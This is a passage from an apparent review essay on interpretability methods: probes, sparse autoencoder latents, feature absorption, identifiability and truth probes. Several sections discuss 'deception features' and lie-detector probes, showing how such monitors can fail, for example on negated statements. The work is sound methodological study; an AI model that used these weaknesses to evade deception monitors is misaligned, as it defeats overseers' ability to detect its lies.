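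of them. The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new set in one way, or in two ways if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. For three points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. When there are no more points than dimensions, it gives 2^p, which is all of them. A linear probe can therefore fit any of the roughly 3 × 10^150 possible labellings of 500 texts. With 4,096 dimensions, almost every labelling is still separable at 7,500 texts, exactly half are at 8,192, and almost none are at 9,000.

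Random labels may be harder to separate on real activations, which can cluster in a small part of the space. If all 500 activations lay in the same 100 dimensions, N would in effect be 100, almost no random labelling would be separable, and a perfect fit would be informative. In practice, perfect fits are common. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear boundary separated the training examples without error in 152 of 168 cases, covering six data sets at 28 layers each. The labels were real, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, so the result does not show that the directions were spurious. But a perfect score on the training examples could not have distinguished a real property from random labels.

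The equations are also a reason to be wary of the phrase "the deception direction", because many directions satisfy them. With 500 equations and 4,096 unknowns, the solutions have 3,596 free dimensions. Training returns one of these solutions, and which one depends on details such as the penalty on large weights.

If a probe was trained on labels assigned by coin toss, testing it on new texts will reveal the problem, because it will get only about half of the labels right. The same test may not reveal that a probe has found a direction for formality rather than honesty, since the honest texts in a new sample from the same source will probably be formal too.

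### Chance hits among many latents

An autoencoder learns its latents without deception labels, so a single latent has much less freedom to fit arbitrary labels than a probe has. Choosing among thousands of latents restores that freedom. Suppose a researcher tests 16,384 latents for a difference in activity between deceptive and honest texts, and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a hit. This threshold is designed to pass 5 percent of unrelated latents, so even if none of the latents has any connection to deception, the researcher should expect 16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819 hits.

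Chance hits remain a problem even when some latents are related to deception. If 200 latents are related and the test finds every one, it will also produce about 809 chance hits, so about four out of five hits will be false. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000003. Even one chance hit then becomes unlikely, but the researcher will miss many weaker associations.

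Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a less severe method to Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents and compared them with the positive or negative labels of 4,096 film-review sentences. For each latent, the method generates a "knockoff", a random imitation with the same pattern of correlations but no connection of its own to the labels. It then fits a regression to the latents and knockoffs together. A latent counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by a large enough margin, and the number of knockoffs whose weights exceed their latents' by the same margin estimates how many discoveries are due to chance. With a target of at most 10 percent false discoveries on average, 129 of the 512 latents passed.

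This is a clear improvement on counting raw hits, but Enkhbayar's conclusions go further than the method allows. Enkhbayar states that the other 75 percent "represent noise or spurious correlations", but a latent can also fail because there are too few sentences, or because a similar latent takes over its weight in the regression. The guarantee relies on treating the latents as normally distributed, an awkward approximation for quantities that are often exactly zero. Passing also shows only that sentiment can be decoded from a latent, not that Pythia uses it.

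Researchers make another selection when they choose examples for a figure. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) states that its main examples were cherry-picked after about an hour of filtering, and it shows the first four latents for comparison. One of these four responds to words like "world" and "global" on one side and to "believe" and "think" on the other. If 1 percent of 16,384 latents looked striking by accident, there would still be 164 to choose from. A good example shows that such latents exist, but a reader who sees nothing else will tend to assume that the rest of the dictionary looks similar.

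### What the training objective rewards

Even a random sample of latents would reflect how researchers train autoencoders. The standard objective adds the error in the rebuilt activation to an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the summed strengths of the active latents. Every latent's direction has length one, since otherwise training could lengthen the directions and shrink the strengths, reducing the penalty without increasing the error.

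Suppose a network has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) that always occur together at strength 1, so the activation is always (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent per feature rebuilds this activation with both latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. An autoencoder with a single merged latent, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds it at a strength of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The error is zero in both cases, but the penalty on total strength is 29 percent lower with the merged latent, so the objective favours merging. The reduction grows with the number of features. For ten that always occur together, the total strength is 10 with separate latents and 3.16 with a merged one.

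When two features always occur together in the training texts, it is reasonable to describe them as one feature of those texts. But that description could mislead anyone who relies on the latent in new texts where one feature occurs without the other.

Merging features can also lower the sparsity penalty when one of them sometimes occurs alone. Suppose (1, 0) represents "animal" and (0, 1) represents "dog", which never occurs without "animal". Texts about dogs then give (1, 1), and texts about other animals give (1, 0). With a separate latent for each feature, the penalty is 2 for dogs and 1 for other animals. If the second latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, the penalty for dogs falls to 1.41 and the penalty for other animals stays at 1. When half the texts are about dogs, the average penalty falls from 1.5 to about 1.21. The first latent now responds to every animal except dogs, an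 effect that interpretability researchers call absorption. A researcher who looked at its responses to cats, horses and whales would probably still label it "animal".

*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates absorption with four known features in a 50-dimensional space. The autoencoder learned one latent for each feature, in exactly the right direction, when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another. Dorrell (2026) derives a general rule in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is active. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both "animal" and "dog" in their ordinary senses, regardless of what the network does.

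Many newer autoencoders replace the L1 penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. This removes one incentive to mix features but can create another. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that mixing features lowers the reconstruction error when the limit is lower than the number of features present. For example, if only one latent can be active, a latent for the first feature leaves an error of 1 on the activation (1, 1), while a latent that mixes both features equally leaves none. *MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes reducing this mixing by adding a penalty on latents that can be reconstructed from a few other directions.

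Shi and colleagues also point out that researchers choose the size of the dictionary without knowing how many features the model has. Some training methods add a term that trains "dead" latents, which never activate, to reconstruct whatever the other latents miss. A dictionary of 16,384 latents will therefore tend to fill up however many separate features the model has.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives an example using points on a circle, which have no separate parts. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs because doing so reduces the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. With n evenly spaced latents, the penalty is highest midway between two of them, where exact reconstruction takes a total strength of 1/cos(180°/n). That is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8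 and 1.01 for 24. Each increase in size lowers the penalty further, so there is no size at which the dictionary has found "all" the parts. A researcher who inspected one of the 24 latents would see it respond to a narrow, consistent range of inputs and could easily name it.

Dorrell proves that as an autoencoder's dictionary grows, it divides the data more finely until every ray has its own latent. A ray consists of all activations that point in the same direction and differ only in strength. This result helps explain a common observation called feature splitting. A small autoencoder may have a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, while a larger one has separate latents for digits and letters in base64. The autoencoder's training objective would produce this split whether or not the network has a general category of base64, so the split is not evidence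 that the network lacks one.

Demian Till had given a similar explanation in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024). Anthropic researchers had found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. Till suggested that the network might represent the word and the subject separately, while the autoencoder reduced its sparsity penalty by giving common combinations their own latents. Till added that rare features might get no latent if combinations of common features took up the available latents.

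Sparse autoencoders can sometimes preserve continuous structure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested them on mixtures of known continuous shapes and found that the result depended on how many latents could be active. With few, the autoencoder scattered each shape over unrelated latents. With an intermediate number, a compact group of latents covered each shape. With many, the latents became redundant and unspecific. Even outside the intermediate range, analyzing which latents tend to be active together could recover the grouping, which someone reading the latents one by one would miss.

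All these derivations describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic activations that packed 256 known features into 64 numbers. In most of the runs, some features could occur only together with others, so the theory predicted merging. None of the autoencoders contained a merged latent by the study's strict definition, and none recovered all the features. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, using latents that mostly pointed in different directions from the features. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the typical feature's closest latent scored between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches reached the required 0.95. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced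 no merges and no full recovery.

Plascencia's result weakens the prediction that autoencoders will merge features, but it doesn't support inferring features from latents. A researcher who judged these dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations would have approved nearly all of them.

However, the autoencoder's design makes a large difference. Plascencia used the most basic type. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also found that this type recovered none of the known features at three levels of sparsity in synthetic data, while three newer designs recovered between 79 and 99.7 percent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that full recovery is possible when features are extremely sparse and do not overlap. So some latents in real models may well be accurate. But the researchers could count correct latents in these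 studies only because they had put the features into the data themselves.

### Two descriptions of one network

Without a list of true features, even a perfect analysis may not settle which features a network has. Suppose a network sees red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, and one layer stores two numbers for each picture. The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. One description of this layer uses two attribute features, colour and shape, each of which can be positive or negative. Another uses four object features, one for each kind of picture, and each feature's direction points to the pair of numbers stored for that kind.

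| Picture | Activation | Attributes (colour, shape) | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | +1, +1 | "red circle" at 1.41 |
| Red square | (1, −1) | +1, −1 | "red square" at 1.41 |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | −1, +1 | "blue circle" at 1.41 |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | −1, −1 | "blue square" at 1.41 |

Both descriptions give the right activation for every picture. Everything later in the network depends only on that activation, so both also give the right output. More pictures of the same four kinds would not help to choose between the two descriptions.

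The features of this layer are therefore not identifiable from the activations. The general reason is the same freedom to transform the axes that word embeddings have. If W is a dictionary and z is the list of strengths, the rebuilt activation is Wz. For any reversible transformation A,

Wz = (WA⁻¹)(Az)

so a different dictionary with different strengths gives an identical result. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a hypothetical pair of latents for speech and music. Without further constraints, an equally good solution could blend speech and music in both latents, and the labels would no longer apply. A low error therefore cannot establish that a dictionary is the correct one.

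Sparsity is meant to provide the missing constraint. For the coloured pictures, an L1 penalty favours the object description, which has a total strength of 1.41 for each picture, over the attribute description, which has 2. But another equally sensible assumption favours attributes. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in some respect. Between a red circle and a blue circle, only one attribute changes, while in the object description one item turns off and another turns on. Someone who assumes that few items change between paired pictures will therefore find colour and shape. If colour and shape always changed together, however, comparing pairs would not separate them.

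*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) led to a disagreement between the researchers and their readers about what the features of a data set were, even though the researchers had built the data themselves. They used two sets of two features and always combined one from each set, like a colour and a shape. Their autoencoders mostly learned the combinations, which the researchers at first counted as a failure to find the true features. One commenter objected that the autoencoder's training data contained no trace of the axes the researchers had in mind. Another showed that the combinations had a lower L1 penalty than the separate features, by a ratio of √2 to 2. One of the researchers agreed that, in their first data set, the features they had called true were not the natural ones.

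*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even with a perfectly stable dictionary, it can be ambiguous which latents are active. In the coloured shapes example, suppose a layer has four numbers, for red, blue, circle and square, and adds up the objects in a picture. A red circle and a blue square give (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1). A red square and a blue circle give (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0), which is also (1, 1, 1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each kind of object can explain this activation in two ways, each with two active latents of equal strength.

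More evidence can still favour one description. If a later layer uses only the first number to decide whether to answer "red", the attribute description explains the computation more simply. If later layers treat each of the four pictures as a special case, the object description is simpler. Which features are real then depends on what the network does with the activation, which can't be determined from the activation alone.

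### Names without error bars

A researcher who has worked through these problems may have a good sense of how doubtful a latent is, but the name they choose rarely conveys that doubt. Suppose the researcher is 90 percent sure of each of the five claims behind "deception feature". If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 33 percent. The name is the same in both cases, so someone who cites "the deception feature" in a later paper repeats the name without the uncertainty.

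adamShimi and Alfour (2023) describe the underlying habit in *Reification bias*, an essay on the website LessWrong. People first postulate a hidden entity to explain what they observe, which adamShimi calls merely a modelling technique, and then treat it as real. The essay does not recommend giving up the habit. It credits many of the biggest advances in science to hidden entities that people took seriously before they could prove them, though it also mentions the ether, which physicists had trouble letting go of. A name like "deception feature" can be useful in the same way if it suggests experiments that could prove it wrong.

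Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht, two humanities scholars and an electrical engineer, argue in The Ideas Letter that language models have automated the second step. They call the sparse autoencoder a "modern, computationally intensive form of factor analysis". Early psychometricians, who measured mental abilities, had to decide for themselves what their factors meant. Interpretability researchers can send the texts that activate a latent to a language model, which returns a label within seconds. On this account, the autoencoder turns a network's activity into separate items, the language model turns those items into concepts, and the two reifications reinforce each other.

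The argument is persuasive because a language model asked for a label will nearly always supply one. Weatherby and colleagues imagine running factor analysis on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews, then asking ChatGPT what each result means. They expect a fluent answer. Paul Meehl observed that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything", so there will usually be some correlation to explain. According to Weatherby and colleagues, once psychometricians believed in g, they used it to explain the statistics they had derived it from, and their belief shaped what they looked for next.

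Their evidence about labels is weaker. They quote three labels from other researchers' experiments, including "numeric values and related words" for the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey". They also assert that there are hundreds or thousands of senseless examples for each clean one, but give no count. The three bad labels were selected from a large dictionary for display, just as the Golden Gate Bridge example was, so they don't show whether most labels fit. That would have to be measured. Even a poor label would not show that the latent it describes is meaningless.

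### Where the likeness to factor analysis ends

The comparison with factor analysis holds for much of the process. Both methods summarise patterns that occur together, and both return a result for almost any data. They also need an added assumption to choose among solutions that fit equally well, and researchers name the results afterwards. Factor analysis usually reduces many test scores to a few factors, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary has more items than the activation has numbers. This gives the autoencoder even more possible solutions, so the difference does not help the case against Weatherby and colleagues.

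Researchers can change a network's activations and run it again, whereas a psychologist cannot set a person's g to a new value and repeat the test with everything else unchanged. Extra schooling may raise someone's scores, but it changes much more than g.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observed activations and outputs do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) produce outputs of 1, 2 and 3. Because the second number is always zero, the output could equal the first number alone, or the first number plus or minus five times the second. Adding 1 to the second number would then change the output by 0, +5 or −5, and no statistic computed from the three observations can determine which. Someone with access to the network can find out by setting the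 activations to (1, 1) and observing the output, but someone with only test scores cannot.

Researchers can also calculate a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number of the activation. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes, which used only observed activations and outputs, in four pairs of models and autoencoders. They removed single latents and recorded whether the probability of the answer went up or down. Where there was any effect, predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for predictions from probes. The probes' low scores may partly reflect latents that are active only earlier in the prompt, because a probe that reads the last position predicts no change for them.

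In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, completes a prompt by naming the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that ranked first in a search based on observed activity made almost no difference, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. They say they chose this example after the main analysis, so the overall percentages are better evidence.

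These results support part of the criticism in The Ideas Letter. A researcher who ranks latents by their activity and then names the top ones is in much the same position as Spearman was with his test scores, and may pick latents that hardly affect the output. But the likeness comes from stopping there. A gradient takes one backward pass through the network for each prompt, so researchers can automate the check of a latent's effect on the output as well as the labelling. This check does not show whether the latent ranked 23rd stands for Turkey, for languages or for something nobody has a word for.

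## Testing whether a probe has found a representation

A probe that predicts a property from a model's activations supports the weakest of the five claims, that the property is decodable. Researchers usually want to make the stronger claim that the model represents the property. They can run the five checks below, in order, to find out which claims the evidence supports.

| Check | Error it can reveal |
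|---|---|
| Test the probe on held-out data | The probe memorised its training examples |
| Run a control task | The probe learned the answers from something simpler, such as which word it is reading |
| Predict the activations from the property | The property accounts for little of what the layer stores |
| Test the probe on shifted data | The probe relies on something that accompanies the property only in the training data |
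| Check the shape | The property needs more than one direction |

### Held-out data and control tasks

A linear probe can fit almost any labels when it has fewer training examples than dimensions, so it should at least be tested on new examples. But new examples often resemble the old ones. Suppose a probe is trained to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that links activations identifying the word "dog" to the label "noun" will usually be right about that word in new sentences too, without any information about grammar.

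In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to test whether a probe has found a representation. They gave each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

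They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly more accurate, and it could have come close to that accuracy by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on its first, but their selectivity was higher (31.4).

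Low selectivity can come from the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts got 74.48 percent of random tags right. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another of the study's tests had suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. If an activation clearly identifies its word, any probe can easily learn the random tags.

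Researchers now often design the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

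A probe can detect a concept even when the layer has no separate unit for it. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each picture. The first is 1 if the shape is red, and the second is 1 if it is a triangle; otherwise each is 0. A red triangle gives (1, 1), a red square (1, 0), a blue triangle (0, 1) and a blue square (0, 0). A probe that adds the two numbers and answers "yes" above 1.5 finds every red triangle, including those in new pictures. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this that the layer has a unit for red triangles.

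If the researcher makes a control task by tossing a coin for each picture, the control probe will get half of the new pictures right, and the red-triangle probe's selectivity of 50 points will look excellent. Tossing a coin for each of the four *kinds* of picture is closer to what Hewitt and Liang did with words. A linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labelings perfectly and gets three quarters of the pictures right in the other two, so it averages 97 percent. The red-triangle probe's selectivity then drops to 3 points, because a probe could have found nearly any other grouping just as easily.

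Pictures with two objects are another good test. If the layer adds the objects' vectors, a red square beside a blue triangle gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the probe detects a red triangle that is not there. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found that real probes also separate objects poorly. With one cartoon face in a picture, probes on the vision model DINOv3 recovered all nine measurements of the face's geometry with correlations of at least 0.98. With two faces, they explained less than about 45 percent of the variance in any attribute.

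### Predicting the activations from the factors

Kutluozen and colleagues mainly argue that a probe can succeed on new data even when the network has learned nothing about the property. For example, a layer might compute thousands of random curved functions of a picture, none of which measures the position of a dolphin in it. But a linear probe is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function of the picture, including the dolphin's position.

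The proof works rather like an opinion poll. The position equals a weighted average over all the random functions that the layer might have contained. The layer supplies a sample of d of them, so the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The error is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, when

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

Here k is the number of factors, K is a bound on the size of the random functions, and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the picture. For two factors, with K = R = 1, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, 4,000 random functions are enough. A probe that fits coin-toss labels fails on new pictures, but this probe still works on them, so testing on held-out data cannot reveal the problem.

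Kutluozen and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, which they call a linear world model. A layer is a linear world model of some factors if its activation f(x) for a picture x has the form

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + e(x)

where z(x) holds the factors, rescaled to have unit variance and no correlation with one another, W gives each factor a direction, and μ is the average activation. The remainder e(x) must be uncorrelated with the factors, and its variance must be at most σ² times the variance that the factors account for. When σ² is small, most of the variation in the activations follows the factors.

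Reverse predictivity tests for this. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the activations, and its forward R² is the share of the factors' variance that it explains. The reverse probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from the factors:

R²(reverse) = 1 − (average squared error of the predicted activations) / (total variance of the activations)

Suppose a layer has 97 numbers. The first follows one factor exactly and has a variance of 4. The other 96 each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. A forward probe predicts the factor perfectly from the first number, so its R² is 1. Predicting the layer from the factor explains only the first number's variance, which is 4 of the 100 units in total, so the reverse R² is 0.04.

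Whether 0.04 is low depends on the rest of the layer. A linear prediction from one factor can move the activation only along a line, so it cannot explain more variance than the layer's single most variable direction has. For r independent factors the ceiling is

C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λs are the variances along the layer's principal directions, from largest to smallest. In the example, the factor's own direction is the most variable one, so the ceiling is also 0.04 and the factor reaches all of it. If the other 96 units of variance lay along two directions with 48 each, the reverse R² would still be 0.04, but the ceiling would be 0.48 and the factor would reach a twelfth of it.

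A third measure, spectral concentration, uses only the r most variable directions. It rescales them to equal variance and calculates the share of the rescaled variance that the factors predict. The result is 1 in the first version of the example and 0 in the second. High scores on these measures are necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen factors.

Forward and reverse scores can differ widely. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues passed two factors through 256 fixed random functions and then through a small network. With 1,024 units, every version of the network had a forward R² of 1.00, even with random weights. The reverse R² was about 0.2 with random weights and 0.78 after the network was trained to report the factors. It reached 0.99 when training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reading a weakly encoded factor takes a large weight,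 so the penalty favours strong encodings.

### Six vision models

To test trained models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 pictures in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. AquaWorld has a dolphin and a turtle where WestWorld has two horses, and four people appear in both. The same 12 position factors determine where everything stands in both styles. The researchers also trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, since a direction for position should not depend on whether the scene is under water. Each table cell gives the result for the trained model, then for the same architecture with random weights.

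| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
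| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

A forward R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because random weights can give 0.74. The reverse R² separates trained from random weights much more clearly, since training multiplies it by seven to eleven. Training has therefore given these models real structure that follows the positions of objects. But the positions reach only about a quarter to two fifths of their ceiling, so these layers are far from linear world models of those positions. Among the DINOv3 models, the largest has a higher forward R² than the smallest but a lower reverse R², perhaps because larger models store more information about other things.

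The transfer results are less uniform. For the base DINOv3 model, using activations averaged over the whole picture, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the same model with random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Training the model clearly helped, but part of what the probes had learned was specific to one style. Probes on CLIP transferred hardly better than probes on CLIP with random weights.

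On some simpler pictures, networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones. On dSprites, a collection of plain shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09 after training and 0.61 with random weights. When a shape's position and size account for much of the variation between pictures, a network that stays close to its input will score well without having learned anything. The scores also depend on how researchers encode the factors. On another collection, 3D Shapes, the trained DINOv3 model went from far behind the random one to slightly ahead when angles were treated as ordinary numbers. The main result is not limited to cartoons, since on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the trained models reached 28 to 36 percent of their ceiling, against 7 to 11 percent with random weights.

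### When a low reverse score misleads

Variance measures how much the activations move, but the rest of the network may not depend on that movement to the same degree. In the 97-number layer, the next layer could use only the first number, and a factor with 4 percent of the variance would then determine everything the network does. A rare feature that appears in one text in a thousand, at strength 10, adds only 0.001 × 0.999 × 10² ≈ 0.1 units of variance, even if the model's answer depends on it every time it appears.

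Kutluozen and colleagues accept this point, writing that reverse predictivity and spectral concentration underweight factors on sparse, faint or superposed directions, which transfer tests or a sparse autoencoder detect better. Their measures suit the claim that a model organises a layer around certain factors, which is often what people mean by a "world model". They are a poor test of whether a layer contains a feature for deception, since such a feature may be important even if it is rare and faint. Only interventions can show whether the model uses it.

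They also warn that a factor can score low even when the layer encodes it faithfully, if the layer places it on a curve. Suppose a layer places the time of day on a circle, like a 24-hour clock face, so that the time exactly determines the activation. If a researcher writes the time as a number from 0 to 24, the reverse R² is 0.30 and the forward R² is 0.61, because 23:59 and 00:01 are far apart as numbers but close together on the circle. Writing the time as two coordinates, a sine and a cosine, raises both scores to 1.

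### Features that need more than one direction

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such cases in language models. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other (a point at the far right must be halfway up) and both are nonzero at most points.

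"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" describes an experiment that grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked them 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups. A probe with a single direction would miss this structure. If the days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), a probe along the horizontal axis gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday and can't distinguish them.

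Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. When the researchers moved an activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything else to its average, this had almost as large an effect in early layers as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly despite having a circle, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

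The circle can itself be reified. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about rain moved it about as much as clock times did. When they steered activations halfway towards the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. A step of the same size outside the plane of the circle moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

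Other results also seem to show that the space between days is empty. When Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that left the day uncertain, activations mostly moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the days. When they steered activations in an early layer around the circle at a steady speed, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They do not call the arrangement spurious, and they add that weekdays may be unusually discrete, so a continuous property such as colour could behave differently. But a smooth curve through seven points is partly the researcher's choice, and it does not show that the points in between represent anything in the model.

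### Probes for truth and belief

Researchers have tested probes most thoroughly on truth, because a probe that showed which statements a model represents as true could reveal when it lies. Two methods looked promising by 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained small networks on statements labelled true or false and found that the networks also worked on topics absent from the training data. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) presented a method that needed no labels.

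Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods for LLaMA 30B. A probe trained on labeled statements about other topics classified 83 percent of statements about science correctly. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it got only 41 percent right, worse than guessing. If the word "not" had no effect on the probe's output, the score would have been about 17 percent, so the word seems to have had only a partial effect. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 53 percent.

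Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many properties coincide with truth in datasets of true and false statements. A probe might respond to statements that are true and contain no negation, or that are true and commonly believed. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives but not all, because researchers can only use statements whose truth they can judge, and these tend to be uncontroversial and easily verified.

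The method without labels, contrast-consistent search, relies on logic instead. It gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe to assign a probability to each version. The probe should be consistent, with the two probabilities adding up to 1, and confident, with one of them near 0. For probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

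Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this objective equally well. For example, a probe that detects whether a question mentions an animal could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for "Are cats mammals?", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for "Is Paris in Spain?". Both terms are zero for both questions, although the probe's outputs depend only on whether an animal is mentioned and not on the answers.

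The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann's unlabelled probes were 50 to 57 percent accurate, mostly because they had learned which statements contained a negation.

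Later work has explained some of these failures. Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that activations can contain two directions related to truth, only one of which reverses under negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) traced both through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified them almost perfectly but got nearly every negated statement wrong. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Testing the early-layer probes only on new affirmative statements would not have revealed the problem.

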